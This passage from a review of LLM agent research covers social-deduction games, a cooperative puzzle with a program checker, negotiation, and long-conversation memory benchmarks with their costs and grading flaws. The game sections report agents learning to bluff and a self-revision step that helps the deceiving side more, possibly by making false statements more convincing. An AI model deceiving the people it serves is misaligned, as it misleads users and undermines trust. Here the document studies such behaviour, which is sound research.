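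Win rates avoid the vague word "reasonable", but they depend on how the opponents play. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues gave advice from past games only to the villagers' side, so that the werewolves could serve as a fixed standard. The werewolves' behaviour changed anyway, presumably because they were responding to different opponents. The villagers' side also learned to bluff from the retrieved experience. Its win rate rose in most cases, but showed no clear trend as the number of stored games grew from 10 to 40.

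Another problem with retrieval in such a game is that it can return a lie as easily as a fact. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, therefore sorted the record by how far the agent could trust it. They treated announcements, votes and the agent's own secret actions as facts. The model rated each player's reliability from 1 to 10. Statements by players rated above 6 were labelled "potential truths" and the rest "potential deceptions". The model also guessed each player's role and cited the entries that supported its guess, and the program dropped statements the model never cited.

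When Xu, Yu and colleagues removed the citations, the agent's win rate fell from 30% to 28% on the villagers' side and from 70% to 67% as a werewolf. In a separate series, they first removed two parts that help the agent choose its actions, and then the whole analysis of the record. Removing the analysis lowered the win rate from 22% to 16% on the villagers' side and from 61% to 54% as a werewolf. Each rate has a reported uncertainty of 2 to 5 percentage points, so the effect of the citations could easily be chance. The evidence that the analysis as a whole helps is somewhat stronger but still inconclusive, and it concerns winning rather than accuracy.

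### Revising a statement in Avalon

In *Avalon's Game of Thoughts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a form of self-refinement. The agent first guesses the other players' roles, thinks privately and drafts a statement. It then imagines how players on each side would react to the draft, and rewrites both its private thoughts and the statement. The other players see only the final statement.

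In one example, an agent plays Merlin, a good player who knows which players are evil and has to hide this knowledge. Without the method, it objected to a proposed team by revealing that it was Merlin, which would let the evil side single it out. With the method, it expressed doubts about the team without revealing its role.

Removing the revision lowered the success rate in all three settings: ChatGPT on the good side, Claude on the good side, and ChatGPT on the evil side. The revision mattered more on the evil side, where players have to deceive.

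The samples were probably small. When both sides used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the good side won 15.0% of games and the evil side won 85.0%. When both used the full method, Wang and colleagues report 19.4% and 70.6%, which do not add up to 100%. The 19.4% may be a misprint for 29.4%, since 5 wins and 12 losses in 17 games would match the corrected figures. A sample of 17 games would be far too small to measure an improvement from 15.0% to 29.4%.

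Wang and colleagues did not measure truthfulness. They had GPT-4 compare more than 2,300 responses from 20 games on concealment, logic, contribution to the team, persuasiveness, information and creativity. Logic comes closest to accuracy, but it covers only whether the speaker's analysis is reasonable and internally consistent. The model has access to the whole discussion when it revises a statement, but the step before revision prompts it to consider only how others will take the statement, not whether it is true. Revision could therefore make a false statement more convincing, which is consistent with its larger benefit for the evil side.

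*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) later used Wang and colleagues' agent, running on the newer GPT-4.1, as both an opponent and a baseline for comparison. Teams of these agents on the good side won 43% of their games on average. Without the revision procedure, teams running on o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, won 40%, and teams running on DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, won 71%. The underlying models differ, so these results can't isolate the effect of revision, but the procedure did not make the GPT-4.1 agents as strong as those running on DeepSeek-R1.

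### Counting false statements

Rahimirad and colleagues also counted false statements directly. Their agent, GRAIL, combines a language model with a probability calculation. The calculation uses the teams, votes and quest results to estimate how likely each player is to be evil. The language model adjusts these estimates after reading the conversation and writes the agent's messages. The researchers compared GRAIL with an agent that uses only a reasoning model.

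After the games, GPT-4.1 checked every message from the good players, comparing claims about past events with the log and ignoring opinions, speculation and strategy. In one flagged message, a player called Kira says the last round failed with Jane on the team, but the team was Paul and Sam. Because the check covered only good players and public events, few of the false claims are likely to be bluffs.

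The table shows the share of messages with a false claim, over 40 games per agent. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model size | GRAIL, using Llama 3.1 | Reasoning agent, using DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 405 (Llama) or 671 (DeepSeek) | 9.2% | 20.1% |
| 70 | 17.0% | 20.5% |
| 8 | 25.4% | 32.6% |

The agents had a short public record in their prompts, but even the most accurate agents together made 2.6 false statements about it per game. The largest reasoning agents made 5.8.

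The judge agreed with human labels on 95 of 100 test messages. It wrongly flagged four and missed one. If it erred as often in the games, it overstated the rates by about 3 points. That is a large error for a rate of 9%, but it does not explain a gap of 11 points. The judge's accuracy on other messages may be lower than 95%, since the researchers used the same 100 messages to choose its prompt.

It is less clear why GRAIL made fewer errors. The agents use different models and receive the game history in different forms. GRAIL's prompt contains the chat from the current round, the estimates of who is evil, and a short list of earlier teams and results. The reasoning agent's prompt contains a detailed log of the game. A short, accurate list may be easier to use than a long log, which would be a reason to select what goes into the prompt. Testing this would require giving the same model both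 forms. The researchers swapped the models between the two agents when they measured win rates, but not when they counted false statements.

GRAIL also generated much less text than the reasoning agent, about 4,000 tokens per game compared with about 45,000, though both read around 126,000. With the largest models, GRAIL took an average of 20 seconds per turn and the reasoning agent took 86, though they ran on different hardware. GRAIL saves this time by moving the inference out of the language model. It doesn't check its drafts, and neither agent used the judge to stop a false message before sending it.

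Win rate was a poor measure of accuracy. GRAIL votes according to its probability estimates, regardless of what it writes in its messages. A version with the smallest model still won 75% of its games, even though the conversation had no influence on its estimates. In games that included human players, teams with GRAIL won 10 of 15 and teams with o4-mini won 4 of 15. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), and the researchers did not report how many of the messages in these games were false.

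### A program that checks every move

The largest measured gains come from a cooperative puzzle. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) placed two agents on opposite sides of a simulated table with four bins. Each object belongs in one bin, and the clues are about where objects go, for example that two belong in the same bin or on the same side of the table. Each agent receives only some of the clues and can reach only some of the bins. On its turn, an agent can move an object, share a clue, ask for one or pass.

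In the tests with a checker, the model produces four candidate actions per turn, and a program selects the first valid one. The program tracks which objects and bins the agent can reach. It also tracks earlier messages, so it can reject a clue that the partner already has. It combines the agent's clues into new ones as well. For example, if A is in the same row as B, and B is in the same row as C, then A and C share a row, so the program rejects a move that would put them in different rows.

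Peng and colleagues tested each model on 300 new games, 100 each with four, five and six objects. They had trained the smaller models on example games beforehand. The table shows how many games ended in success when agents could both share and ask:

| Model | Without checker | With checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with written reasoning | 51% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B, without written reasoning | 14% | 32% |
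| Llama 3 8B, with written reasoning | 30% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with written reasoning | 59% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with written reasoning | 45% | 81% |

The checker raised success rates by 10 to 40 percentage points across all models and forms of communication. It also raised Llama 3.1's success rate from 31% to 76% on puzzles larger than any in its training.

An ordinary program does this grounded check, so the results show how much a model gains when a reliable check filters its drafts. This setup is close to the favourable case in the theory, where a check almost never accepts a wrong draft. The results are no evidence that GPT-4o could have found its own mistakes.

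Simpler checkers helped much less. With Llama 3.1 and written reasoning, the success rates were:

| What agents may say | No checker | Checks physical rules | Checks past messages | Checks both, plus inferred clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share and ask | 59% | 66% | 65% | 89% |
| Share only | 37% | 39% | 46% | 65% |
| Ask, and share only when asked | 57% | 62% | 55% | 83% |

Most of the gain came from the inferred clues. To supply them, the program has to solve as much of the puzzle as the agent's knowledge allows. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this part is the hardest to transfer, because each new task needs its own algorithm. A shop's agent could use a program to check delivery dates against a database, but no program can derive everything that follows from a customer's messages.

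The check against past messages, which is the closest to a consistency check in conversation, had effects of +6, +9 and −1 points. With 300 games per setting, a difference has to reach about 8 points to be clearly more than chance, so only the +9 qualifies. The check catches repeated clues and pointless questions but does not establish whether a statement is true.

False statements were probably not the agents' main problem. When Llama 3.1 agents could share and ask, sharing the wrong clue in reply to a question made up only 0.2% of all sharing, with or without the checker. The common errors were moves that conflicted with the clues, which fell from 28% to 14% of all actions with the checker, and redundant sharing, which fell from 60% to 39% of the clues shared. Even with the checker, a third of all actions contained some error. One likely reason is that the program can only choose among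 the model's four candidates, and if the model misinterprets a clue, all four may contain the same mistake.

The checker also shortened the Llama 3.1 agents' games from an average of 22 actions to 16. But with the checker, the model wrote four candidates for each action, so it produced about 65 drafts per game instead of 22. Requesting one candidate at a time and stopping at the first valid one would require fewer drafts.

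Llama 3.1 agents with no communication, written reasoning or checker were among the most successful, completing 85% of games. The game rejects wrong placements, so an agent can keep trying bins until one works. Success in the puzzle is therefore a weak measure of how well agents communicate.

Peng and colleagues saw the same pattern when 30 people each played 12 games with the agents. Pairs succeeded in 92% of games with an agent that could share and ask and in 91% with a silent one, and needed almost the same number of steps. But the game rejected an average of 3.6 placements with the silent agent and 1.9 with the talking agent, and participants found the silent agent more confusing. They tried to talk to it about three times per game, although it never answered. All the agents in this study used the checker, so the study doesn't show whether people benefit from checking.

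### A ledger for negotiators

A negotiator who forgets an earlier offer may contradict it or give away more than intended. *GENEGO* (2026) describes an agent with three additions to the usual prompt. A ledger lists every offer the agent has made or accepted. A partner model estimates what the other side wants most. A tit-for-tat rule governs concessions and keeps the agent above the value at which it should walk away.

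The agent averaged 22.0 points per negotiation on a benchmark with several issues to settle, compared with 19.1 for a strong agent that relied on its prompt alone, a gain of 15% (p < 0.001). But the comparison adds all three parts at once, so it is unknown how much of the 2.9-point gain came from the ledger.

The partner model predicts the partner's priorities well. It compares issues in pairs and uses the dialogue to estimate which matters more to the partner. The Bradley-Terry formula then assigns each issue *i* a strength *w*ᵢ, so that the chance of the partner preferring issue *i* to issue *j* is *w*ᵢ/(*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ). Sorting the issues by strength gives a ranking, which matched the partner's exact order of priorities on 82% of turns and the top priority on 97%.

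Knowing what a partner wants may not by itself earn an agent many points. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues gave agents information about the other side's preferences. The agents represented these preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but the informed side did not reliably get better deals. It often made concessions without gaining much on the issues that mattered to it.

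The concession rule is thus a more likely source of *GENEGO*'s gain, because it directly limits what the agent gives away. The rule may still need the ledger, since tit-for-tat requires knowing who conceded what. Removing only the ledger would test this. The test should count contradictions as well as points, because an agent can contradict an earlier offer and still get a good deal.

### Separating the steps

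None of these studies switches retrieval, refinement and checking on and off separately in the same agent. Tanaka and colleagues' Werewolf agent comes closest to combining retrieval with checking. Each time it can speak, it retrieves up to three relevant entries from its earlier thoughts and strategy notes. The model forms four new thoughts and scores each from 1 to 5, partly on whether expressing it would contradict past statements. If nobody has addressed the agent, it normally speaks only when a thought scores at least 4. The model then writes the sentence the agent says, which nothing checks.

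Ten people watched 60 games, half of them played by the full agent and half by a simpler one that decided when to speak by judging whose turn it was. They rated how natural and consistent the discussion was, giving the full agent 4.5 out of 7 and the simpler one 4.2. Neither this difference nor the differences in the other five ratings were statistically significant. Four people preferred the simpler agent overall, three preferred the full one, and three had no preference.

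The full agent made five model calls at each opportunity, compared with two for the simpler one. Viewers often complained that the full agent's players failed to answer direct questions, which Tanaka and colleagues attribute to the delay from the extra calls. Some viewers found its arguments better supported. Tanaka and colleagues had only one viewer per game, so they could have missed a moderate improvement, and they did not count false statements or contradictions.

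A clearer experiment would use the same model in all eight combinations of the three steps and count false statements about public events, as Rahimirad and colleagues did. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of false messages from 20% to 15%, it would need about 900 messages with a step and 900 without it, if messages were independent. But errors seem to cluster within games. The reported standard error for the largest reasoning agent was 2.09 points, compared with 1.18 for 1,150 independent messages. Allowing for this clustering, the experiment would need about 100 games with the step and 100 without. Each game could count towards all three comparisons, so 25 games for each combination would be enough to estimate the average effect of each step. Testing whether one step makes another unnecessary would take more games.

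## Tests of retrieval from long conversations

Agents in games usually combine retrieval with other steps, which makes it hard to measure what retrieval contributes. In memory benchmarks, researchers isolate its effect by asking an agent questions about a finished conversation and varying only how the agent retrieves information from it.

### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

LoCoMo, one of the two benchmarks that most studies use, consists of ten casual conversations between two speakers. *Memory in the LLM Era* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that they average 588 messages in 27 sessions. That is about 16,000 tokens, which fits easily into a current model's context window. LoCoMo has 1,986 questions, but researchers usually drop 446 "adversarial" ones, which ask about something the conversation never mentions. Wolff and Bennati (2026), in *Cost and Accuracy of Long-Term Memory in Distributed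 Multi-Agent Systems*, explain that scores on these questions depend on both the quality of retrieval and the model's readiness to refuse. Dropping them makes the test less informative about reliability, because they are the questions most likely to lead an agent to make something up.

LongMemEval has 500 questions about conversations between a user and an AI assistant. Each question comes with its own history. In the short version, LongMemEval-S, these histories average 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens. Some questions have no answer in the history.

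The sample questions below are illustrations, not items from the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Type | Sample question | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Single-hop | What breed is Maria's dog? | A fact from one session |
| LoCoMo | Multi-hop | Which sports has Tom tried since he moved? | Facts from several sessions |
| LoCoMo | Temporal | When did Maria start her new job? | The date of a message that says "last week" |
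| LoCoMo | Open-domain | Would Tom enjoy a vegan restaurant? | The conversation and general knowledge |
| LoCoMo | Adversarial | What did Tom name his boat? (He has none.) | To notice that the answer is missing |
| LongMemEval | User fact | What did I study at university? | Something the user said |
| LongMemEval | Assistant fact | Which hotel did you recommend in Lisbon? | Something the assistant said |
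| LongMemEval | Preference | Can you suggest a film for tonight? | The user's tastes |
| LongMemEval | Multi-session | How many plants have I bought this year? | A count across sessions |
| LongMemEval | Knowledge update | Where do I work now? | The latest of several values |
| LongMemEval | Temporal | How long after my interview did I get the offer? | Two dates and a subtraction |

The model judge compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. LongMemEval has separate grading instructions for different types of questions. If a question asks about a fact that has changed, a reply that gives the updated value passes even if it also mentions the old one. For preference questions, the judge compares the reply with a description of a good reply instead of a single correct answer.

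LoCoMo grading can be lenient. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt instructing the judge to be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the reference. A judge that took this literally would accept "a coral necklace" when the reference is "a shell necklace". Wolff and Bennati chose a stricter prompt and took the majority of three verdicts.

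### Rereading everything or building a memory

Fu and colleagues compared full context with seven systems that build a memory. GPT-6 Luna, without intermediate reasoning, built every memory and answered every question, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. Their own system, SoMem, keeps the original messages and has the model write linked documents about each topic. To answer a question, the agent searches and reads in several steps and can follow a link from a document to the messages it is based on.

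| Method | What the agent draws on | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S | Cost of the LoCoMo test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Every message | 84.2% | 65.8% | $25 to $31 (estimate) |
| SoMem | Topic documents and original messages | 89.0% | 76.5% | $230 |
| E-mem | Evidence reconstructed from selected episodes | 86.3% | 65.2% | not reported |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts, updated as they change | 80.3% | 72.8% | $6.75 |
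| LightMem | Facts condensed in stages | 78.0% | 74.5% | $6.46 |
| Nemori | Whatever the model failed to predict | 72.5% | 66.4% | not reported |
| A-Mem | Linked notes | 60.1% | 62.8% | $35 |
| MemoryOS | Short-, medium- and long-term stores | 56.2% | 53.0% | not reported |

The cost estimate for full context multiplies 1,540 questions by 16,000 to 20,000 tokens per question, at Fu and colleagues' price of one dollar per million input tokens.

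On LoCoMo, full context beat five of the seven memory systems. On LongMemEval-S, where the histories are about seven times as long, three memory systems clearly beat full context, and a fourth beat it by less than a point. Whether selecting from the history helps therefore depends partly on its length, but also on the type of question. Full context was the best method for facts that had changed, getting 92.3% right compared with 77.6% for SoMem. On questions about dates and durations, it got only 42.1% right, compared with 73.3% for SoMem. An agent might do best to reread the whole conversation when asked for the sofa's new delivery date, but might do better with dated notes when asked how many days the delivery had been delayed.

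The model used can affect accuracy more than the memory method. Replacing GPT-6 Luna with DeepSeek V4 Flash in SoMem raised accuracy on LongMemEval-S from 76.5% to 90.2%, a larger gain than SoMem's lead over full context.

Wu, Lin and colleagues ran twelve memory systems on the same open models. With the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, accuracy on LoCoMo ranged from 9.9% for MemoChat to 80.8% for Zep, which stores facts in a graph with the dates when they were true. Ten of the twelve systems did better with this model than with a version a third its size. Nearly all systems scored lower on longer histories, and early evidence was harder to recover than recent evidence. The comparison does not test plain search or giving the model the full history, so it does not show whether any of the memory systems is worth building.

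Search speed also varied widely. The fastest system, MemTree, found its entries in 25 milliseconds, while a graph version of Mem0 took 3.8 seconds because it called a model during the search.

### How good is plain search?

Wolff and Bennati compared three commercial memory products, Mem0, Graphiti (the engine behind Zep) and cognee (which combines a graph with embeddings), with full context and a plain embedding search. Accuracy on LoCoMo questions was 81.1% with Mem0, 78.3% with plain search and 77.2% with full context, and the differences between these three were not statistically significant. Accuracy was about 56% with Graphiti and about 55% with cognee. The tests simulated a network in which a small coordinating agent sends questions to a larger model in the cloud, and slowing the connection did not measurably change accuracy.

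Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LYCHEEMEMORY V2*, also used GPT-4o-mini and found almost the same accuracy for full context. Their result for plain search was nearly 29 points lower. The table compares LoCoMo scores across studies:

| Method | Fu and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna | Wolff and Bennati, GPT-4o-mini | Li and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Wu, Lin and colleagues, Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
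| Full context | 84.2% | 77.2% | 76.4% | – |
| Plain embedding search | – | 78.3% | 49.7% | – |
| Mem0 | 80.3% | 81.1% | 58.6% | 71.6% |
| A-Mem | 60.1% | – | 60.8% | 51.6% |
| Zep or its engine | – | 56.0% | – | 80.8% |

Search settings explain the gap in plain search better than differences in grading do. Grading is an unlikely cause because the two GPT-4o-mini studies agree on full-context results. Wolff and Bennati stored each message separately and retrieved twenty, while Yuan and colleagues retrieved five chunks of three turns each and reached 77.9% with GPT-5-mini. Wu, Lin and colleagues found that results improved substantially as the number of retrieved entries rose from one to ten, but little after that.

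Fu and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on 100 LoCoMo questions with GPT-5.6 Luna. Accuracy was 94% with SoMem, 89% with full context, 64% with one keyword search and 52% with one embedding search. SoMem's 30-point lead over keyword search is far beyond chance, but a better-tuned search would probably have narrowed it. A weak search baseline can therefore make a new memory system appear to be a large advance.

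Companies that sell memory systems also have an interest in the test settings. According to Wolff and Bennati, Mem0's developers published a score of 66.9% for their product, and Zep's developers then reported 75.1% for theirs and 66.9% for Mem0. The independent test reversed that order, although it used the grading prompt from Graphiti's evaluation.

Wolff and Bennati also told the model not to answer when the retrieved text was insufficient, so that they could count wrong answers separately from missing ones. Plain search gave wrong answers to 10.6% of questions, Mem0 to 10.5%, full context to 13.2% and Graphiti to 18.4%. Graphiti also left 25.6% unanswered, more than twice the share for plain search. A single accuracy score counts both as failures, but confident wrong answers hurt reliability more because they mislead users rather than just inconvenience them.

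### Notes or the original messages

In systems such as SoMem and Li and colleagues' LycheeMemory, a model organises the conversation in advance, which is meant to help the agent remember it better. Other researchers argue that a good search of the original messages makes this step unnecessary.

*When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* makes the case for search with an agent that looks through the raw log by keyword up to four times. Each hit comes with the two turns before and after it. The agent can restrict the dates, and the program skips sessions it has already returned. The ranking also favours sessions with many matches. If a turn ranks *r*₁ by its own words and its session ranks *r*₂, its score is

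1/(60 + *r*₁) + 1/(60 + *r*₂)

A turn ranked tenth from the top-ranked session scores 0.031, higher than the top-ranked turn from the fortieth-ranked session, which scores 0.026. This helps retrieve replies like "Of course", which contain no useful keyword but are next to messages that do.

The agent averaged 58.2% over six tasks, compared with 53.2% for HippoRAG 2, the best system that builds a structured memory, and 48.8% for a single keyword search. These averages are weak evidence about conversation because the suite presents long-context datasets as gradually growing histories. The baseline scores also come from an earlier paper. On LongMemEval, which consists of chats, the agent led HippoRAG 2 by 0.6 points, or about two of the 300 questions.

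A second test used GPT-5-mini and 50 questions from LongMemEval-S. The agent averaged 93.2%, the best structured memory 86.0% and full context 82.0%. The agent's lead over the structured memory is three or four questions. When the researchers allowed the agent only one search, its accuracy fell to 84.7%, and on 15 questions with much longer histories it fell from 89.3% to 68.9%. When they kept the repeated searches but removed the neighbouring turns, session ranking, date filter and skipping of old sessions, accuracy on the 50 questions was 78.7%. The agent therefore needs both more than one search and enough surrounding text to understand what it finds.

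In *Back to Basics*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a single search and score each session by its best-matching turn. Many systems instead represent a whole session by one vector, which blurs a single relevant remark among dozens of others. In the sessions that held LoCoMo answers, 18,360 of 29,705 turns shared no word with the answer. Scoring by best-matching turn raised the share of needed sessions that ranked in the top three from 50% to 69%. A model then removes everything irrelevant to the question, and another call writes the answer.

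Judged accuracy on LoCoMo rose from 40.3% with ordinary retrieval to 43.4% with the new scoring and 48.8% with the removal step. Wu, Chen and colleagues report 1,403 tokens per answer, compared with 20,078 for full context. The 1,403 figure almost certainly excludes the text that the removal step reads, since the retrieved sessions alone take up about 2,700 tokens. The total would then be roughly 4,000 tokens, still a fifth of full context. On another benchmark, LongMTBench+, judged accuracy was higher with full context (67.4%) than with the new method (64.2%), although the new method's answers shared more words with the reference answers.

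An experiment in SoMem provides the strongest evidence on this dispute. Fu and colleagues kept the agent and its stored memory fixed and blocked access to one part at a time. Without the topic documents, the agent still answered 86.0% of LoCoMo questions correctly by searching the original messages, 2.9 points lower than with full access (95% interval 0.9 to 5.0). Without the original messages, it answered 80.3% correctly, 8.6 points lower than with full access (6.1 to 11.7). Most of SoMem's performance therefore comes from repeated search of the raw record, which is what its critics recommend. Removing the timeline, the links between documents or the list of recent entries had no statistically significant effect.

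Other studies also support keeping the originals. With the best of their three search methods, Yuan and colleagues measured 81.1% for raw chunks, 77.3% for extracted facts and 73.3% for summaries. Summaries did better only under keyword search, by 3.5 points. Wu, Lin and colleagues concluded that memory systems should keep the raw messages.

Notes can still help if the model writes them with enough context. LycheeMemory waits until the topic changes and then has the model process the whole stretch, which averages 5.8 turns on LoCoMo. It detects a change when a new exchange differs in meaning from both the average of the current stretch and the exchange just before it. With GPT-4.1 mini, LycheeMemory scored 89.2%, compared with 81.9% when the model processed every exchange as it came in and 82.4% when it processed stretches of fixed length. Processing every exchange also used four times as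 many tokens. But LycheeMemory searches the original messages as well as its notes, so its score doesn't show how well notes work alone.

### Failing to find a message and failing to use it

An agent can give a wrong answer because the right message never reached the model, or because the model misread it. To separate these cases, Yuan and colleagues had a judge mark each retrieved entry as relevant or irrelevant and then sort the wrong answers into three categories. A wrong answer counted as a failure to find information if the retrieved text was insufficient, and as a failure to use it if at least one retrieved entry was relevant. The third category was for answers that contradicted the retrieved text.

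The last column is calculated from their figures. It gives the error rate on the questions where the search did not fail.

| What the system stored | Search | Failed to find | Failed to use | Contradicted the text | Error rate when the search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | Keywords | 35.3% | 5.1% | 0.4% | 8.5% |
| Raw chunks | Embeddings | 15.8% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 7.6% |
| Raw chunks | Both, reranked by a model | 11.4% | 6.2% | 1.2% | 8.4% |
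| Extracted facts | Keywords | 46.3% | 3.9% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Extracted facts | Both, reranked by a model | 15.1% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 9.0% |
| Summaries | Both, reranked by a model | 18.2% | 7.1% | 1.4% | 10.4% |

Moving from keyword search to the reranked combination cut retrieval failures to about a third for raw chunks and extracted facts. For summaries the drop was smaller, from 29.8% to 18.2%. Better search hardly changed how well the model used the text it retrieved. If search never failed and the model still misused the text about 8% of the time, accuracy would be about 92%. Any further gain would have to come from a model that uses the text better or from less distracting text.

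Both categories include errors that their names don't describe. Some failures to find occur because the model left out a detail when it wrote the memory, so no search could recover it. Failures to use also include questions that need two messages but for which the search returned only one.

Even so, the figures show limits to what self-verification can achieve. In the best configuration, 18.8% of answers were wrong. Checking answers against the same retrieved entries could catch at most the 7.4% of answers that misused or contradicted those entries. For most of the other 11.4%, the program would have to detect that evidence was missing and search again to correct the answer, as in the sofa example.

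### When a memory pays for itself

A memory costs something to build and something to consult. Suppose building takes *B* tokens, answering from the memory takes *R* tokens per question, and rereading the whole conversation takes *F*. The memory uses fewer tokens overall after

*N* = *B* / (*F* − *R*)

questions. If *R* is as large as *F*, that never happens.

Li and colleagues measured *B* and *R* for several systems with GPT-4.1 mini. The break-even points below assume that rereading takes 16,000 tokens for a LoCoMo conversation and 115,000 for a LongMemEval history.

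| Benchmark and method | Accuracy | Tokens to build | Tokens per question | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, full context | 84.8% | 0 | about 16,000 | – |
| LoCoMo, A-Mem | 68.8% | 1,459,900 | 5,560 | 140 |
| LoCoMo, TiMem | 83.8% | 489,500 | 10,710 | 93 |
| LoCoMo, LycheeMemory | 89.2% | 204,100 | 4,010 | 17 |
| LongMemEval-S, full context | 66.2% | 0 | about 115,000 | – |
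| LongMemEval-S, A-Mem | 71.6% | 1,264,300 | 15,460 | 13 |
| LongMemEval-S, TiMem | 75.8% | 620,900 | 11,360 | 6 |
| LongMemEval-S, LycheeMemory | 92.2% | 304,700 | 8,880 | 3 |

When histories are long, building a memory starts to save tokens after far fewer questions. But LongMemEval asks only one question per history, so on this test even LycheeMemory uses nearly three times as many tokens as giving the model the full history. The comparison also counts input and output tokens equally. Output tokens cost more, and building a memory produces many of them, so it would take more questions to save money than to save tokens.

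Wolff and Bennati estimated the costs in dollars. For ten conversations and about 1,525 questions, full context cost $10.01 in model calls, all for answering. Mem0 cost $4.82 to build and $0.27 to use, so it breaks even with full context after about 75 questions per conversation. Graphiti needs about 93 and cognee 22, though both are much less accurate. Plain search cost $0.01 to set up and $0.40 to use, so it is cheaper than full context from the first question. Mem0 saves so little per answer compared with plain search that it would need about 5,600 questions per conversation to break even. Including processor time, memory and network traffic, plain search cost $0.65, or 6% of the total for full context and 12% of the total for Mem0.

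The break-even points against full context may be too low. At the list price of GPT-4o-mini, Wolff and Bennati's bill corresponds to about 44,000 input tokens per question, more than twice what Wu, Chen and colleagues measured for the same conversations. At 20,000 tokens per question, Mem0 would break even after about 170 questions instead of 75.

A live agent looks back at the conversation for every reply, not just for questions at the end, and early on it has little to reread. If half of the messages are the agent's own, Wolff and Bennati's prices imply that Mem0 would become cheaper than full context after about 160 replies. With the lower token count, Mem0 would not become cheaper within a LoCoMo conversation.

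Caching further weakens the case for building a memory. At the discount described earlier, cached text costs a twentieth of the normal rate, so a cached LoCoMo conversation costs as much as 800 fresh tokens and a cached LongMemEval history as much as 5,750. Every memory in the table uses more tokens than that per question. While the cache lasts, none of them would save money, so a developer would build one only to improve accuracy.

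SoMem costs more than full context even without caching. Building it for LoCoMo cost $119, and each question then cost about 7 cents, while rereading the conversation would cost about 2 cents. In a sample of 100 questions, the agent read an average of 77,000 tokens per answer, several times the length of the conversation, because each step resends the earlier results. On the whole test, SoMem gave about 73 more correct answers than full context, at an extra cost of nearly $3 each. Charging cached input at a tenth of the price would reduce SoMem's total from $230 to $96, but caching would make full context cheaper too.

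Whether more reasoning increased token use depended on the benchmark. Fu and colleagues raised GPT-6 Luna's reasoning setting from none to the highest level on BEAM, a benchmark with longer conversations. Its score rose from 57.9 to 61.8 out of 100, while its average token use fell from 117,000 to 104,000 per question. On LoCoMo, the same change increased token use and did not improve the score.

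Users also notice delay. Wolff and Bennati's figures work out to 4.5 seconds per answer for plain search, 4.8 for Mem0 and 9.2 for full context. Mem0 needed another 2.7 seconds to process each incoming message. An agent can do this processing while the user types the next message, but until it finishes, the memory may lack the newest information.

### Faults in the tests

Scores can depend heavily on which model grades the answers. Fu and colleagues had two models grade SoMem's answers on a version of BEAM with histories ten times as long. GPT-4o-mini passed 69.3% of them and GPT-6 Sol passed 84.1%. This 15-point gap is larger than most of the differences between memory systems. Fu and colleagues had not systematically compared either model's grades with those of human graders.

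Mistakes in the answer key matter most when scores are close to the maximum. With stronger models writing and reading SoMem's documents, twelve combinations all scored between 90.1% and 93.3% on LoCoMo. The highest and lowest scores differ by 48 questions, so a few dozen wrong reference answers could change the ranking. Graders that accept any answer on the right topic would make the combinations even harder to tell apart.

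LoCoMo's 1,540 questions also come from only ten conversations. A system that misses one important session may fail many questions at once, so the sample is effectively smaller than it looks. Wolff and Bennati allowed for this by comparing systems conversation by conversation. The names of the question types are unreliable too. Wolff and Bennati report that models given the full conversation answer 90% of open-domain questions correctly, the highest score for any type, while Fu and colleagues report 46%, the lowest. One of the studies has probably switched the labels.

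Most LoCoMo studies drop the unanswerable questions, so their results show little about how often systems invent answers. BEAM includes 40 such questions. Full context scored 32.5 out of 100 on them, SoMem 23.8, and the best system, MemoryOS, 42.5. Forty questions are too few to rank the systems, but every system often answered when it should have said that the conversation did not contain the information. On another 40 questions about contradictory statements in the history, full context scored 25.6 and SoMem 36.6.

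Memory systems that answer questions well may not do well on other tasks. Wu, Lin and colleagues also tested eleven of their twelve systems on tasks such as planning a group trip, where later steps depend on earlier ones. MemOS, which came second on LoCoMo with the same model, completed 6.4% of these tasks, one of the lowest rates. The best system completed only 12.5%.

The largest gap in these tests concerns facts the agent states without being asked. The agent can tell from a benchmark question that something in the history matters, and the question supplies words to search for. In ordinary conversation, the agent has to notice for itself that the history matters. Suppose the furniture shop's customer asks for someone to assemble the sofa, and the agent replies that it has booked a fitter for 14 March, "the day your sofa arrives". The customer never asked for the delivery date, so nothing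 prompted the agent to look it up. If the date is wrong, a benchmark would count the mistake only if it included a question about the delivery date.

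## Experiments that change what an agent sees of earlier messages

To measure how earlier messages affect an agent's work, researchers give it the same task several times and remove, restate or corrupt part of the message history. If nothing else changes, a difference in accuracy beyond the usual variation between runs must come from what the agent saw. These experiments can use tasks such as writing a program or placing an order, while memory benchmarks only show the effect on answering questions.

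### The same task in one message or several

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) designed the test that most later studies adapt. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. One is an arithmetic problem in which Jay needs 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a model playing the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one more piece per message. The other tasks are writing programs, database queries and calls to software tools, captioning tables, and summarizing documents.

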